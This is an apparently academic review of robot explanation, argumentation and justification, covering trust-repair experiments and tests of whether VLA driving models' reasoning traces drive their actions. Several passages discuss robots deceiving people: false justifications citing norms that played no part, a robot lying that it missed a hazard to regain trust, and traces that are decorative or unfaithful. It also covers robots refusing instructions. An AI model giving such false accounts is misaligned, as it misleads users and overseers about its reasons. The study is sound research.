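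To test the protocol, the researchers asked 14 people to play *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railways, against a human opponent. A program predicted the opponent's routes, partly by tracking where the opponent was looking, and sent the player its predictions with explanations through a chat window. In one exchange, the program predicted that the opponent would build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player disagreed, saying that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The program accepted the player's claim and added that the opponent was now looking at El Paso.

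Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, people departed from the expected order, for example by starting an argument before they had an answer to their last question. A hidden researcher followed the protocol when writing the program's messages, so one side of every conversation was bound to fit, which makes the result less impressive. The study shows that people can talk in this way without instruction, but it did not measure whether they understood the predictions any better.

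### Who has to prove what

*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the explainer, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecutor, so the other party gets the benefit of the doubt when the two sides are evenly matched. The explainer states an explanation, which the other party can question or deny. To win, the explainer has to answer every question and attack.

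If either party rejects the other's last argument and leaves, the result is a draw. The system then records two conflicting positions, each consistent and able to be defended. This would suit many disputes with robots better than forcing one side to win. For example, a delivery company and a wheelchair user might agree on every fact about the ramp and still rank speed and access differently.

The method for settling disputes assumes that the parties already agree on the state of the world and on the language and logic they use. The kerb-ramp argument depended on whether there was somewhere else to wait, so the parties would have to settle that fact by some other means.

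### Trials with people

Sklar and Mohammad Azhar used a treasure hunt to test argument between people and a robot. The robot searches rooms that the person can't enter and sends back what its sensors detect. The person and robot gain points as a team for identifying treasures correctly and lose points for mistakes. Moving, sensing and communicating use up the robot's limited energy, so the team has to decide carefully where to look.

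In an example from Sklar and colleagues, the robot proposes searching region 1 for treasure, and the person says she would prefer region 4. The robot asks for her reasons instead of simply complying, in case she knows something that makes the treasure more likely to be in region 4.

Each participant in the trial played once with a robot that argued as a peer and once with a robot that obeyed without question. Black and Sklar report that teams with the arguing robot performed significantly better on a range of objective measures. People also trusted that robot more and were more confident in the solutions reached with it.

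This is the best evidence that arguing with a robot can help people get a job done. However, the arguing robot could also disagree and suggest alternatives, which the obedient one could not. A robot that said "I'd try region 1 instead" without giving reasons might have produced some of the same benefit. The trial also concerned decisions the team had not yet made, so it is only indirect evidence about explaining an action afterwards.

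*Dialectical reconciliation* is closer to explanation. It has the same aim as model reconciliation, but the robot doesn't need to know in advance what the person believes, because it can learn this from her questions and arguments. In the user study for *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), which 97 of the 100 people recruited finished, participants had to work out why a home robot called Roomie seemed to have lost its internet connection. One group received a single explanation, which assumed that they believed what the introduction had told them. Exchanges with several questions improved understanding and satisfaction in that study. But people who ask more questions also receive more information, so the benefit may come from the extra facts as much as from the chance to argue.

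Tang and colleagues, whose robot estimates how much a person believes it, tested their method on 143 people using an AI assistant that argued about whether an invented venue was suitable for a company event. In each round, participants rated their trust in the assistant's argument and chose one of five ready-made replies. Among the 99 people who stayed for three rounds, average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.55 and then to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

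The researchers treat the rise in trust as a success, but the venue didn't exist, so nobody could check whether Blitzcrank deserved more trust at the end than at the beginning. The participants also couldn't make arguments of their own. Trust might have risen just as much if Blitzcrank had been wrong and merely persistent.

### When several people disagree

A robot in a home or hospital may have to answer to more than one person. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a robot that tests how frail older people are, and mediates when a caregiver and the person being tested want different things. Their method allows arguments to support as well as attack one another, and gives each argument a base score τ between 0 and 1. The program works out the final strength σ of an argument from the strengths of those that bear on it:

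$$E=\sum_{\text{supporters}}\sigma\;-\sum_{\text{attackers}}\sigma$$

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}\tau+(1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^{2}}{1+E^{2}} & \text{if } E>0\\[8pt] \tau-\tau\,\dfrac{E^{2}}{1+E^{2}} & \text{if } E\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose that the caregiver wants to repeat a walking test, with an argument of strength 0.6, and the patient objects that she doesn't feel safe, with an argument of strength 0.4. Each argument supports one option and attacks the other, and both options start at 0.5. The robot then detects a risk of falling, which counts against repeating the test with a strength of 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

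| | Repeat the test | Don't repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With the caregiver's and patient's arguments | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| After the robot detects a risk of falling | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The robot would now decide not to repeat the test, and anyone could see that the risk of falling had changed its decision. People can add or withdraw arguments at any time without retraining the robot. If two options tie, the robot can ask people for more information.

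Civit and colleagues demonstrate the method on an illustrative case and analyse how changes to the base scores affect the decision. They don't present it as a trial with patients and caregivers. The scores are also an obvious point of dispute. In this example, a score of 0.2 for the risk of falling would make the options tie, and the patient would want to know who chose that score.

### Objections and replies

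People in a dispute rarely stick to permitted moves. A wheelchair user in the road is more likely to shout "You're in my way, and there's loads of room behind you!" than to ask whether a given state could come about. Her sentence contains most of arguments B and D, but a program has to extract them. *Argument mining* software tries to do this by identifying the premises and conclusions in ordinary language and how they relate.

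Language models could make this much easier. Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues propose combining them with formal argumentation, which would give chatbots a clearer basis for their replies. A language model could turn what people say into arguments and put the robot's replies into plain words, while a separate program worked out which arguments stood up to the objections against them. Castagna, McBurney and Parsons cite an earlier finding that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could produce many types of argument but that most were fallacious. That finding is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. But a model can still omit or misstate an argument, and the program that evaluates the arguments could not detect the error.

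A more serious difficulty is that the robot may contain no arguments to extract. The Forbes Avenue robot couldn't have assessed argument B, because it had no concept of blocking anyone. A language model could invent arguments for a robot that runs on a VLA model, but a person might then defeat an argument that had played no part in the robot's movement. The robot would concede but still do the same thing the next day. The Tufts researchers' demand for a true report of the decision therefore still applies, even if the robot argues well.

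One reply is to make the arguments decide what the robot does. In Civit and colleagues' system, the option with the strongest support determines how the robot acts, so the graph records that decision, and a person can change the behaviour by changing the graph. A learned controller could still carry out the movements. This approach works for choices that designers have identified in advance, such as whether to repeat a test, but nobody at Starship seems to have foreseen a dispute about where on the corner to wait.

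Winning an argument is also different from being right. In an example from Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, one person predicts rain, citing the wind, dark clouds and the forecast on Channel 717. The other replies that Channel 717 is very unreliable. If the first person accepts this, she loses, but it may rain anyway. Someone who is right about a robot can likewise lose because they can't think of the decisive fact in time, especially if the robot speaks fluently and has far more information. It helps to put the burden of proof on the robot and to keep a record of the argument so that someone else can reopen it later.

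Perhaps a robot should also avoid starting some arguments that it could win. Black and Sklar imagine an elderly woman, Ellie, who can't find her pills. She tells her carer which rooms she has been in that day. Her robotic wheelchair points out that she also watched television in the living room, which she denies. The robot is probably right, and the pills are in the living room, but it may have embarrassed her and revealed something she wanted to keep private.

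The protocols also barely specify what happens after the robot loses the argument. Sklar and colleagues assume that a party who accepts a claim will update its beliefs, but leave the details for later work. Dennis and Oren put belief changes outside the scope of their paper. Mahesar and Parsons end the dialogue when the planner can't defend its plan, without requiring it to make a better one. A change in behaviour matters most to the person at the kerb, because an admission of error does little for her if the robot stays on the ramp. The ShopWorld robot, which could drop a rule when its owner told it to, did at least change its later behaviour.

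Finally, the person won the argument with the Forbes Avenue robot only because the attacks ran in one direction. By Sklar and colleagues' definition, arguments with opposite conclusions rebut each other, so if B attacks A, A also attacks B. Even if C were defeated, A and B would still attack each other, and the grounded extension would contain neither. D and C would be deadlocked too, unless the robot had a rule that a fresh camera image outweighs an old map. Someone must also have decided that keeping a ramp clear matters more than waiting in the robot's usual place. Dung's theory can apply that priority once a designer supplies it, but it provides no way to judge whether the priority is right.

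## The view that a robot must justify what it did

Whether keeping a ramp clear matters more than waiting in the usual place is a question about what is right, and describing a robot's map or planner can't answer it. People ask such questions mainly when a robot has done something they think it shouldn't have. Some researchers hold that the robot then owes them a justification, which usually means showing that it broke one norm to follow a more important one.

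*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a child who throws a rock at a window. If his parent demands an explanation and he begins to describe how he bent down and picked up the rock, she will stop him, because she wants to know why he thought throwing it was acceptable. A robot that answered a complaint with its sensor readings would likewise be describing how it acted without justifying the action.

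### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers distinguish a *motivating reason*, which is what moved someone to do something, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of doing it whether or not the person had it in mind.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between motivating and normative reasons with a man called John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. That is his motivating reason, and it explains what he did. But his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk, and John knew that. On balance, the normative reasons were against donating.

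A person can also do something for which there are good reasons without being motivated by them. A healthy woman might give blood only to impress a colleague. There are strong normative reasons to give blood, but none of them motivated her. If she said afterwards that she did it to save lives, she would be citing a good reason for giving blood but misreporting why she gave it.

### Trusting a machine that nobody can explain

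Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by a machine's decision need normative reasons for it, not motivating ones. They write about software that makes predictions or allocates scarce resources, but they mean the argument to apply to automated decisions generally.

LIME, one of the best-known programs meant to explain complex models, takes a single decision, such as refusing a loan to a man called Steve, and builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer in his case. It then reports what mattered in the simple model, perhaps Steve's income. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different simple model. Babic and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve with a straight line, which can follow the curve closely at one point but not everywhere. Steve expects to hear why the lender's system refused him, but he gets a rationalisation, and if he later discovers this, he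 may trust the system even less.

They also deny that trust depends on understanding. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, and people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. Understanding is not enough for trust either. Suppose a simple program allocated donated organs fairly, except that it cut a patient's chances by a tenth if she drove a red sports car. Anyone could understand this program, and they would stop trusting it once they did.

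Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with appeal courts. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She does not investigate whether the trial judge secretly favours the police, for example because he used to be a prosecutor. Zerilli used judges to make a similar point, but required a system's stated reasons to predict what it would do, while Babic and colleagues ask only that the system be reliable and its decisions justifiable.

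For Babic and colleagues, justifying a decision takes moral argument. They imagine a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm gives the first 50 places to the white patients, and Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. It is hard to see what could justify this order. If the hospital had drawn lots, someone might defend the result by arguing that the procedure was neutral, though Babic and colleagues think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to distribute organs. They don't settle how much weight procedures and outcomes should each have, and suspect it depends on the setting.

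They are sceptical of leaving this reasoning to a machine. A program can find out what most people believe is right, but most people may be wrong, as supporters of slavery were. This is a problem for anyone who wants robots to justify themselves on the spot. On this view, a robot could at most repeat a justification that people had already worked out, and that justification might not cover the case of the person at the kerb.

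### Why someone in charge needs the machine's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the person who has to answer for a decision. In their example, a human resources manager called Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because she is a Black woman. Herbert is to blame, and the law can hold him to account. If his company instead used a fully automated hiring system that ranked April last for the same reason, she would suffer the same wrong, but perhaps nobody would have wronged her. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

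Baum and colleagues argue for closing the gap both for the sake of justice and because people who can expect blame have an incentive to be careful. Blaming only the developer may not be enough, because the developer may have been unable to foresee the discrimination, and companies that bought the system would have no reason to check its recommendations.

Their solution is often to have a person make the final decision, but this alone doesn't close the gap. People are to blame only for what they could have known they were doing. If Herbert rejects April on a system's recommendation and can't find out that it depends on her race, he may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. He therefore needs an explanation of the recommendation, and Baum and colleagues think the best one would give the system's reasons.

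Justification matters most when the person and the system disagree. In one example, a system gives the best recommendation its information allows, but its user knows something that, combined with that information, would show the recommendation is terrible. If the system doesn't reveal its reasons, she can't put the two together, and it seems wrong to blame her for the result.

### Testing the two arguments

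April's case is a problem for the claim that justification is enough. Suppose she had less management experience than the other applicants. The company could truthfully say so, and this would be a good normative reason for ranking her last. The ranking would look justified even though the system had relied on her race. Herbert could not find the discrimination by examining the stated reason, however carefully.

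The court analogy doesn't support the argument, because Babic and colleagues allow an exception. They accept that an appeal court would want to know about evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe, however sound the written opinion was. But a bribe is a motivating reason, and if it counts, hidden reliance on race should count too, and somebody needs a way to detect that reliance.

Babic and colleagues could reply that the pattern of decisions would expose the system, as it does in the kidney queue. That works for a company that ranks thousands of people, but less well for Herbert, who is filling one post. A pattern also has to be explained before anyone can decide whether the policy behind it is justified. In another example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The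 policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if staff are failing to recognise illness in Black patients.

A different difficulty for Baum and colleagues is that the machine may have no reasons of the kind Herbert needs. Babic and colleagues think this is normal for large models trained on images or text. They and Arnold's group at Tufts both cite a 2019 paper by Robbins, but draw different lessons from it. Arnold and colleagues take it to show that a black box shouldn't make a decision that is unacceptable without a direct explanation. Babic and colleagues like its suggestion that people should ask for an explanation of the decision rather than of whatever made it. But they reject Robbins's claim that anyone who already knows which considerations are acceptable doesn't need machine learning. A law school could agree to judge applicants only on grades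 and test scores, for instance, and still need help working out how much each should count.

The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern people in different positions. Tom wants to know whether the hospital has treated him fairly, and an honest defence of its policy may satisfy him. Herbert has to decide whether to accept one recommendation, so he needs to know what it was based on. A nurse who approves a robot's plan is in Herbert's position. A pedestrian is closer to Tom's, but she also has to decide whether to walk in front of a robot, and she can't learn what it is about to do from a defence of company policy.

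As far as the published accounts show, nobody was in Herbert's position on Forbes Avenue. Baum and colleagues' remedy assumes that a person can consider each decision before it takes effect, which is impractical for every stop a delivery robot makes. Responsibility then has to rest with the people who designed and deployed the robot, but they can escape it if they could not have foreseen the problem.

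### Experiments on justification

Malle and Phillips, in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, studied what happens when norms conflict. When a robot has to break one norm to keep another, somebody will disapprove whichever it chooses. In three experiments with 3,596 people in total, they compared explanations, which gave only the reason a robot had acted, with justifications, which also included the norms and values the action had upheld.

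Justifications did more than explanations to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when the person thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Malle and Phillips conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action while still believing that it can make trustworthy decisions in general. If so, a justification might persuade the wheelchair user that the robot considered the right kinds of things, even if she still disagrees with the delivery company about the ramp.

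That would be reasonable to believe if the robot had weighed the norms it named, but much less so if it had only named them.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, found a limit to what such accounts can do. Participants carried out a simulated military mission with a virtual human or robot partner that led the way and warned of danger. At one point they came upon a hazard that the partner had not warned them about. The partner then said either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk because it put the mission first.

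Participants rated the partner repeatedly for ability, for benevolence (whether it cared about their welfare) and for integrity (whether it followed principles they found acceptable). The results were the same for human and robot partners:

| What the partner said | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed to detect the threat | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
| It chose the faster route despite the risk | Repaired | Not repaired | Not repaired |

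The account of the choice is close to a justification, since it describes what the partner valued, but it failed on the qualities that a justification should restore. This may be because Malle and Phillips studied people observing a robot's action, whereas the partner in the military task had risked the participants' own safety. People may find it easier to respect a robot's priorities when somebody else bears the risk. The partner also said only that the mission came first, without arguing that it was worth the danger.

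Kox and colleagues found that it mattered to people whether the robot had missed the danger or accepted it, even though the hazard was the same whichever account they heard. This doesn't fit neatly with earlier work they cite, which suggests that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (Banks and Koban, 2021), a social robot explained its morally ambiguous behaviour as advancing its own interests, advancing those of others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. The choice of explanation made no significant difference to moral judgements or trust when people watched the robot on video, and little difference when they were in the same room as the robot. The clearest exception concerned behaviour related to liberty and oppression, where people held the robot less responsible if it said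 it was doing what was normal.

Banks and Koban's finding doesn't directly contradict Malle and Phillips, because each of the five accounts offered some reason for the behaviour. The study mostly compared one kind of reason with another, rather than a justification with a bare explanation. But it does cast doubt on whether a designer can win people over by choosing the right value to mention. The exception, an appeal to what is normal, is also a little worrying because it seems to have worked as an excuse, whereas Baum and colleagues want a system's reasons to make it clearer who is responsible for a decision.

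Robots that enforce rules especially need to justify their actions, because they tell people what to do without the authority of a police officer or a guard. In *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026), Ye and Robert studied fairness in how security robots treat people and in how they distribute decisions among them. Clear explanations and consistent enforcement both increase trust, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's summary of the result, *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026).

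A guard robot that says "Nobody may enter without a badge" is stating a norm and also claiming that it applies this norm to everyone else. The person it has stopped sees only her own case, but she can wait to see how it treats the next visitor. If it lets him through without a badge, she has good grounds for rejecting its justification.

Justifying an action does not reliably restore lost trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a robot's mistake. In one study in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust, none of the four fully restored it. *When Robots Say No* therefore has the robot explain itself while it is still doing the unwelcome thing, which is also when a person in the road would need the explanation.

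### Refusing an instruction and saying why

A robot may also need a justification before it acts, when somebody tells it to do something it shouldn't. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes robots that can refuse an instruction and give the rule behind the refusal. The robots run on DIARC, a control system developed by Scheutz's group at Tufts, and go through four checks in order before obeying. The first three examples in the table come from the group's demonstrations, and the last is invented.

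| Check | Question | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Is this person entitled to give the instruction? | It won't hand over a mug that belongs to someone else. |
| Capability | Can the robot do it? | It can't squat, because it doesn't know how to crouch. |
| Obligation and permission | Is it obliged, or at least permitted, to do it? | It won't walk backwards, because it has no rear sensors. |
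| Conformity with norms | Would it break a norm the robot must obey? | It won't push through a queue of patients. |

By the definitions used here, the refusal to squat is only an explanation, since there is nothing wrong with squatting, but the refusal to hand over the mug is a justification. In the mug demonstration, a man tells a robot called Andy to give him the mug. Andy replies, "I should not give you the mug", and the man accepts this after Andy adds that the mug belongs to Ravenna and that Andy would need Ravenna's permission.

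To reach that answer, Andy uses one fact, that the mug is Ravenna's, and one general rule. In simplified form, the rule is

$$\text{belongsTo}(x,y)\wedge\neg\text{hasPermitted}(y,a,x)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\text{proper}(a,x)$$

It means that if *x* belongs to *y*, and *y* has not permitted *a* to use it, then it is not proper for *a* to use it. The program works as follows:

1. It interprets the man's words as a wish that Andy should have given him the mug.
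2. It looks up what giving requires, and finds that it must be proper for Andy to use the object.
3. It applies the rule to Ravenna's mug, finds no record of her permission, and concludes that using the mug would not be proper.
4. It rejects the instruction, and takes the reasons for its reply from the "if" part of the rule.

As in ShopWorld, Andy's justification is generated from the same rule that determined its action. The justification is therefore faithful, and the reason that justifies the action (the normative reason) is also the reason Andy acted (the motivating reason).

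Scheutz and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, in which a hidden person controlled the robot, people were open to robots refusing their commands, especially when the robots gave a reason. They also think robots can be franker than people, who may hide foolish mistakes to avoid embarrassment. A robot has no reputation of its own to protect, but its manufacturer does and might prefer the robot to be less frank. Scheutz and colleagues argue that making robots less frank would backfire, because people would blame the robot just as much and would be more likely to blame innocent humans too.

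A robot's refusal can be maddening even when it gives its real reason. When a woman tells one of the robots to walk backwards, it says that it has no rear sensors. She assures it that the area behind it is safe, and it answers that it can't know this, "because I do not trust you". A delivery robot with those rules could honestly and sensibly justify refusing to reverse off a kerb ramp, but its refusal would leave the person in front of it in the road. Scheutz and colleagues want robots to consider good advice from people with no authority over them, such as a shopper who points out that an aisle is blocked. But a robot can take such advice only if it can check it or has some basis for trusting a stranger.

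### Norms that played no part

In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Scheutz and colleagues object to justifications that don't reflect how the robot made its decision. A robot that says its action fell under a guideline, or broke one for the sake of another, is making a claim about how it works and how it chose that action, not just reciting a script to reassure someone. If the guideline plays no part in the robot's design, the claim is false, and using it to calm people down is manipulation.

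Suppose the robot on Forbes Avenue had said, "I'm waiting here so that I don't block anyone in the road." This would have sounded considerate and appealed to a good norm, but the robot had no concept of blocking anybody. A person who believed it would expect the robot to give way when she came up the ramp, and might start crossing. A crude explanation such as "My map tells me to wait here" would have been much more useful to her.

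Babic and colleagues can avoid this objection if the speaker is careful. A company can honestly say "It is right for our robots to wait off the road", because that defends the policy without claiming that any robot thought about it. "I waited to protect you" implies that the robot did think about it. But the second statement is more natural for a robot to make, and listeners may take the first to mean the same thing.

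This objection becomes more serious as justifications become more effective. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023) warns that if a robot can't do a task any better next time, successfully repairing trust will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't, and may put them in physical danger. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, participants had only the partner's own explanation of why it had led them into the hazard. A robot that had knowingly taken the risk would therefore have recovered more trust by pretending it had missed the danger. A designer who used trust ratings to decide what a robot should say would be rewarding that lie.

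People consider some robot deceptions worse than others. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) asked participants how different deceptions might be justified. Participants seemed able to understand a robot that lied about the outside world out of kindness, as a person might. They offered the fewest justifications when a robot concealed something about itself, and were most likely in that case to say that someone other than the robot was involved. A robot that invents a norm claims a concern it lacks rather than hiding an ability it has, but it still misrepresents itself, and people who found out might well blame the company.

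### Would a false justification have worked just as well?

The experiments on justification measured how people reacted to what a robot said, but they did not test whether it mattered that the robot had acted on the norms it cited. Ratings taken right after the justification would probably have been the same if the robot had not acted on those norms, because participants could not see inside the robot and a false justification can use the same words as a true one.

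The closest evidence comes from Lebrun and colleagues' cookie experiment, in which the robot told an untrue story about eating with friends. People who found the story less plausible trusted the speaker's competence and morals less. This suggests that people penalise an account when they notice it is false, though the experiment didn't vary the story. The falsehood was also easy to notice, whereas a robot that lies about its priorities gives no such clue.

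A better test would keep the words and the visible behaviour the same, and change only what controls the robot. Imagine a hospital robot that holds a lift on the ground floor for a minute, which makes a visitor wait. A porter then arrives with a patient in a bed. One version of the robot has a rule that patients in beds go first, and held the lift because it had detected the bed. The other has a timer that always holds the lift for a minute on that floor, so the patient was simply lucky. Researchers could show three groups the same film, with different accounts:

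| Group | What held the lift | What the robot says | What it does if a bed comes on the third floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True justification | The rule | "I held it because patients in beds go first." | Holds the lift |
| False justification | The timer | "I held it because patients in beds go first." | Leaves |
| True explanation | The timer | "A timer makes me hold it for a minute on this floor." | Leaves |

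Everyone would rate their trust in the robot and then predict what it would do on the third floor. They could pay a small amount to send a porter ahead to hold the lift, which would give their prediction some consequence. They would then see what the robot did and rate their trust again.

If Malle and Phillips's result holds here, people should at first trust the robot more after hearing either justification than after hearing the true explanation. Those who heard the false justification should then be the least likely to send a porter when the patient needs one. Their second rating would show how much trust they lose once the robot's behaviour has exposed the lie. If their trust fell below that of people who heard only about the timer, designers would have a practical reason to avoid false justifications. If it stayed higher, people would be forgiving the robot because of a value it never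 had, and trust ratings could not be used to decide whether a justification was good enough.

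## Do the reasons a learned robot gives drive what it does?

The five views differ on whether an account has to be faithful and whether it has to improve the listener's judgement of the robot. Arnold and colleagues insist on faithfulness, whereas Zerilli accepts a simplified reason if it predicts what the machine will do. Planning researchers want every correction to match the robot's own model. A robot can win an argument with reasons that had no part in its decision, and those who want robots to justify themselves disagree about whether the robot must have acted on the norms it cites. Only studies of people can show whether accounts improve judgement, but researchers can test faithfulness on the robot itself by changing its stated reason and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Most of these experiments date from 2026, and their results differ from robot to robot.

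### Narrators and reasoning traces

Robots that learned their behaviour have no planner that developers can rerun under different rules, so developers mostly get explanations from them in one of two ways. Some attach a language model to the robot. The robot logs what it detected, what instruction it had and how it moved. When somebody asks a question, the language model reads the log and writes an answer.

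A narrator can accurately report anything in the log, but the log may not show why the robot acted. Suppose a log shows that a delivery robot detected a dog and stopped a second later. It doesn't show whether the dog made the robot stop, and the network might have reacted to a shadow. The narrator will probably say the robot stopped for the dog, because dogs are a common reason for stopping, and its answer will read the same whether or not it is right.

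Other developers train a VLA model to write a reasoning trace before it moves. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes one version, embodied chain-of-thought, in which the robot writes out its plan, its current sub-task and details such as the positions of objects and its own gripper. The network then takes this text and the camera image as input and produces the movement. The trace can therefore influence the action, unlike a narrator's account, which comes too late. But the network may ignore the text and choose its movement from the image alone, or respond to the text in a way that has little to do with its meaning.

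Developers often add reasoning traces because writing out the steps can improve performance, and explanation is a secondary benefit. Writing them takes time, so *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* uses reasoning only during training. The finished robot therefore produces no trace for people to read.

*DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced a model of the same name for controlling robot arms, warns that training a robot to copy example reasoning traces doesn't guarantee that the traces it writes will affect its actions. Unless the training also ties the two together, the trace may be "harmful or decorative". Training a model to act can also weaken its understanding of causes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on, and found that the driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect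 in road scenes.

### A car that has to decide through named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional tried to avoid both problems by building the explanation into the controller. Their system, CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), sits in the middle of the neural network that plans a car's path. It translates the network's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The last part of the planner must then use those concepts to choose the path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and designed it to imitate the original planner so that the car would drive no worse.

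*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers took it away. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. A narrator working from a log of detected objects might well have blamed the cone, as the driver did.

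In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist because an emergency system separate from the planner applied the brakes. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but CW-Net's display showed that it hadn't. CW-Net described the planner faithfully, but the planner hadn't caused the stop, so anyone reading such a display has to know which part of the car it describes.

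The guarantee also has limits within the planner. CW-Net can show that the planner responded to a stopped vehicle, but not why the earlier part of the network registered one. It can report only the concepts its designers chose. Each concept's name is only a label for a number, and if the number labeled "close to cyclist" also carried information about something else, the planner could use that information without the display showing it.

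### What a faithful trace would have to do

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, precisely define faithfulness for robots that write out their reasoning before they act. They distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves what the robot does. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, training a network to write about road scenes might make it better at driving, even if the car's actions don't depend on what it has written.

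Their own driving model writes a description of the scene, then a reason for the next move, then a decision such as "keep lane" or "turn right", and finally produces a path. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the description should mention the tree and the clear lane beside it, the reason should be that the car can get around it, and the decision should be to change lanes.

The trace is faithful if changing a step changes the action accordingly. Let *o* be what the car observes, *z*₁ to *z*_K the steps it writes, and *a* its action. The definition is

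$$p\big(a\mid do(z_k=z'_k),\,o,\,z_{<k}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\sim p(\cdot\mid z'_k)}\big[\,p(a\mid z_K)\,\big]$$

The left side is the probability of each action after someone overwrites step *k* with *z′*ₖ and leaves the observation and the earlier steps unchanged. The right side is the probability of that action if the car writes the remaining steps based on the replacement and then acts on the last one. (𝔼 is the average over the different ways the remaining steps could turn out.) If the two sides are equal, the camera image can affect the action only through the text. For example, if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if it would have stayed in its lane based on the image alone.

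Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. The words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is, so a car that steered by them alone would soon hit something. Foutter and colleagues assume that each step sums up everything relevant that came before, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A more practical requirement would be that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes and the image guides how the car carries it out.

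Overwriting traces on a large scale is impractical during training, so the researchers use a substitute. They check whether five pairs of things agree:

- the scene and the description
- the description and the reason
- the reason and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the reason and the path

Each pair scores 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the scores are multiplied together:

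$$\mathcal{F}(\tau)=\prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}R(u,v)$$

Here *u* and *v* are the two members of a pair, *R* is the pair's score, and 𝒞 is the set of five pairs. A single inconsistency makes the total zero.

Foutter and colleagues sketch a proof that every faithful trace passes this check, given a perfect judge. In a faithful trace, each step comes only from the one before it, so anything in a later step must be traceable to the earlier ones. But an unfaithful trace can pass too, because a car could compute its path directly from the image and generate a consistent explanation alongside it.

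Passing the consistency check is necessary only if the car uses words in their ordinary sense. Imagine a car that always turned left after writing "turn right". It would satisfy the definition, because its text would control its path, but it would fail the check. No known model does exactly this, but at least one responds to its own text almost as strangely.

### Replacing what a car has written

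In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three driving models in a simulator by replacing the text each had written and keeping everything else the same. To check that the replacement procedure itself had no effect, they also fed each model's text back to it unchanged. The planned path stayed exactly the same in all 24 checks.

The first test measured how well each model's stated intention matched what it did. ORION did best, with matches of 74 to 100 per cent depending on the situation. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 fell to 13 per cent in one situation. It tended to slow down early, and was already crawling while its stated intention was still to slow down.

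The replacements reversed this ranking. When the road was empty, Nguyen and colleagues gave ORION a trace it had written earlier while braking, then scrambled and meaningless versions.

| Text given to ORION | Steps at which it planned to travel less far | Average change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| A braking trace it had written itself | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
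| The word "depicts", over and over | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The text clearly affected ORION's path, but its meaning didn't. The text with the largest effect was a word that happened to appear in every trace on that route. Of the traces the researchers wrote by hand, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to what the words meant. It planned to travel 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds when its text mentioned a car in the way, and 0.08 metres more when the text was an instruction to accelerate. These effects built up as it drove, and after 5.9 seconds with text about a car that wasn't there, it had covered 20.1 metres less than usual. On another route, it kept getting stuck because its text described imaginary speed bumps and animals. It finished none of the four trials with its own text, but finished every time when the researchers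 replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate.

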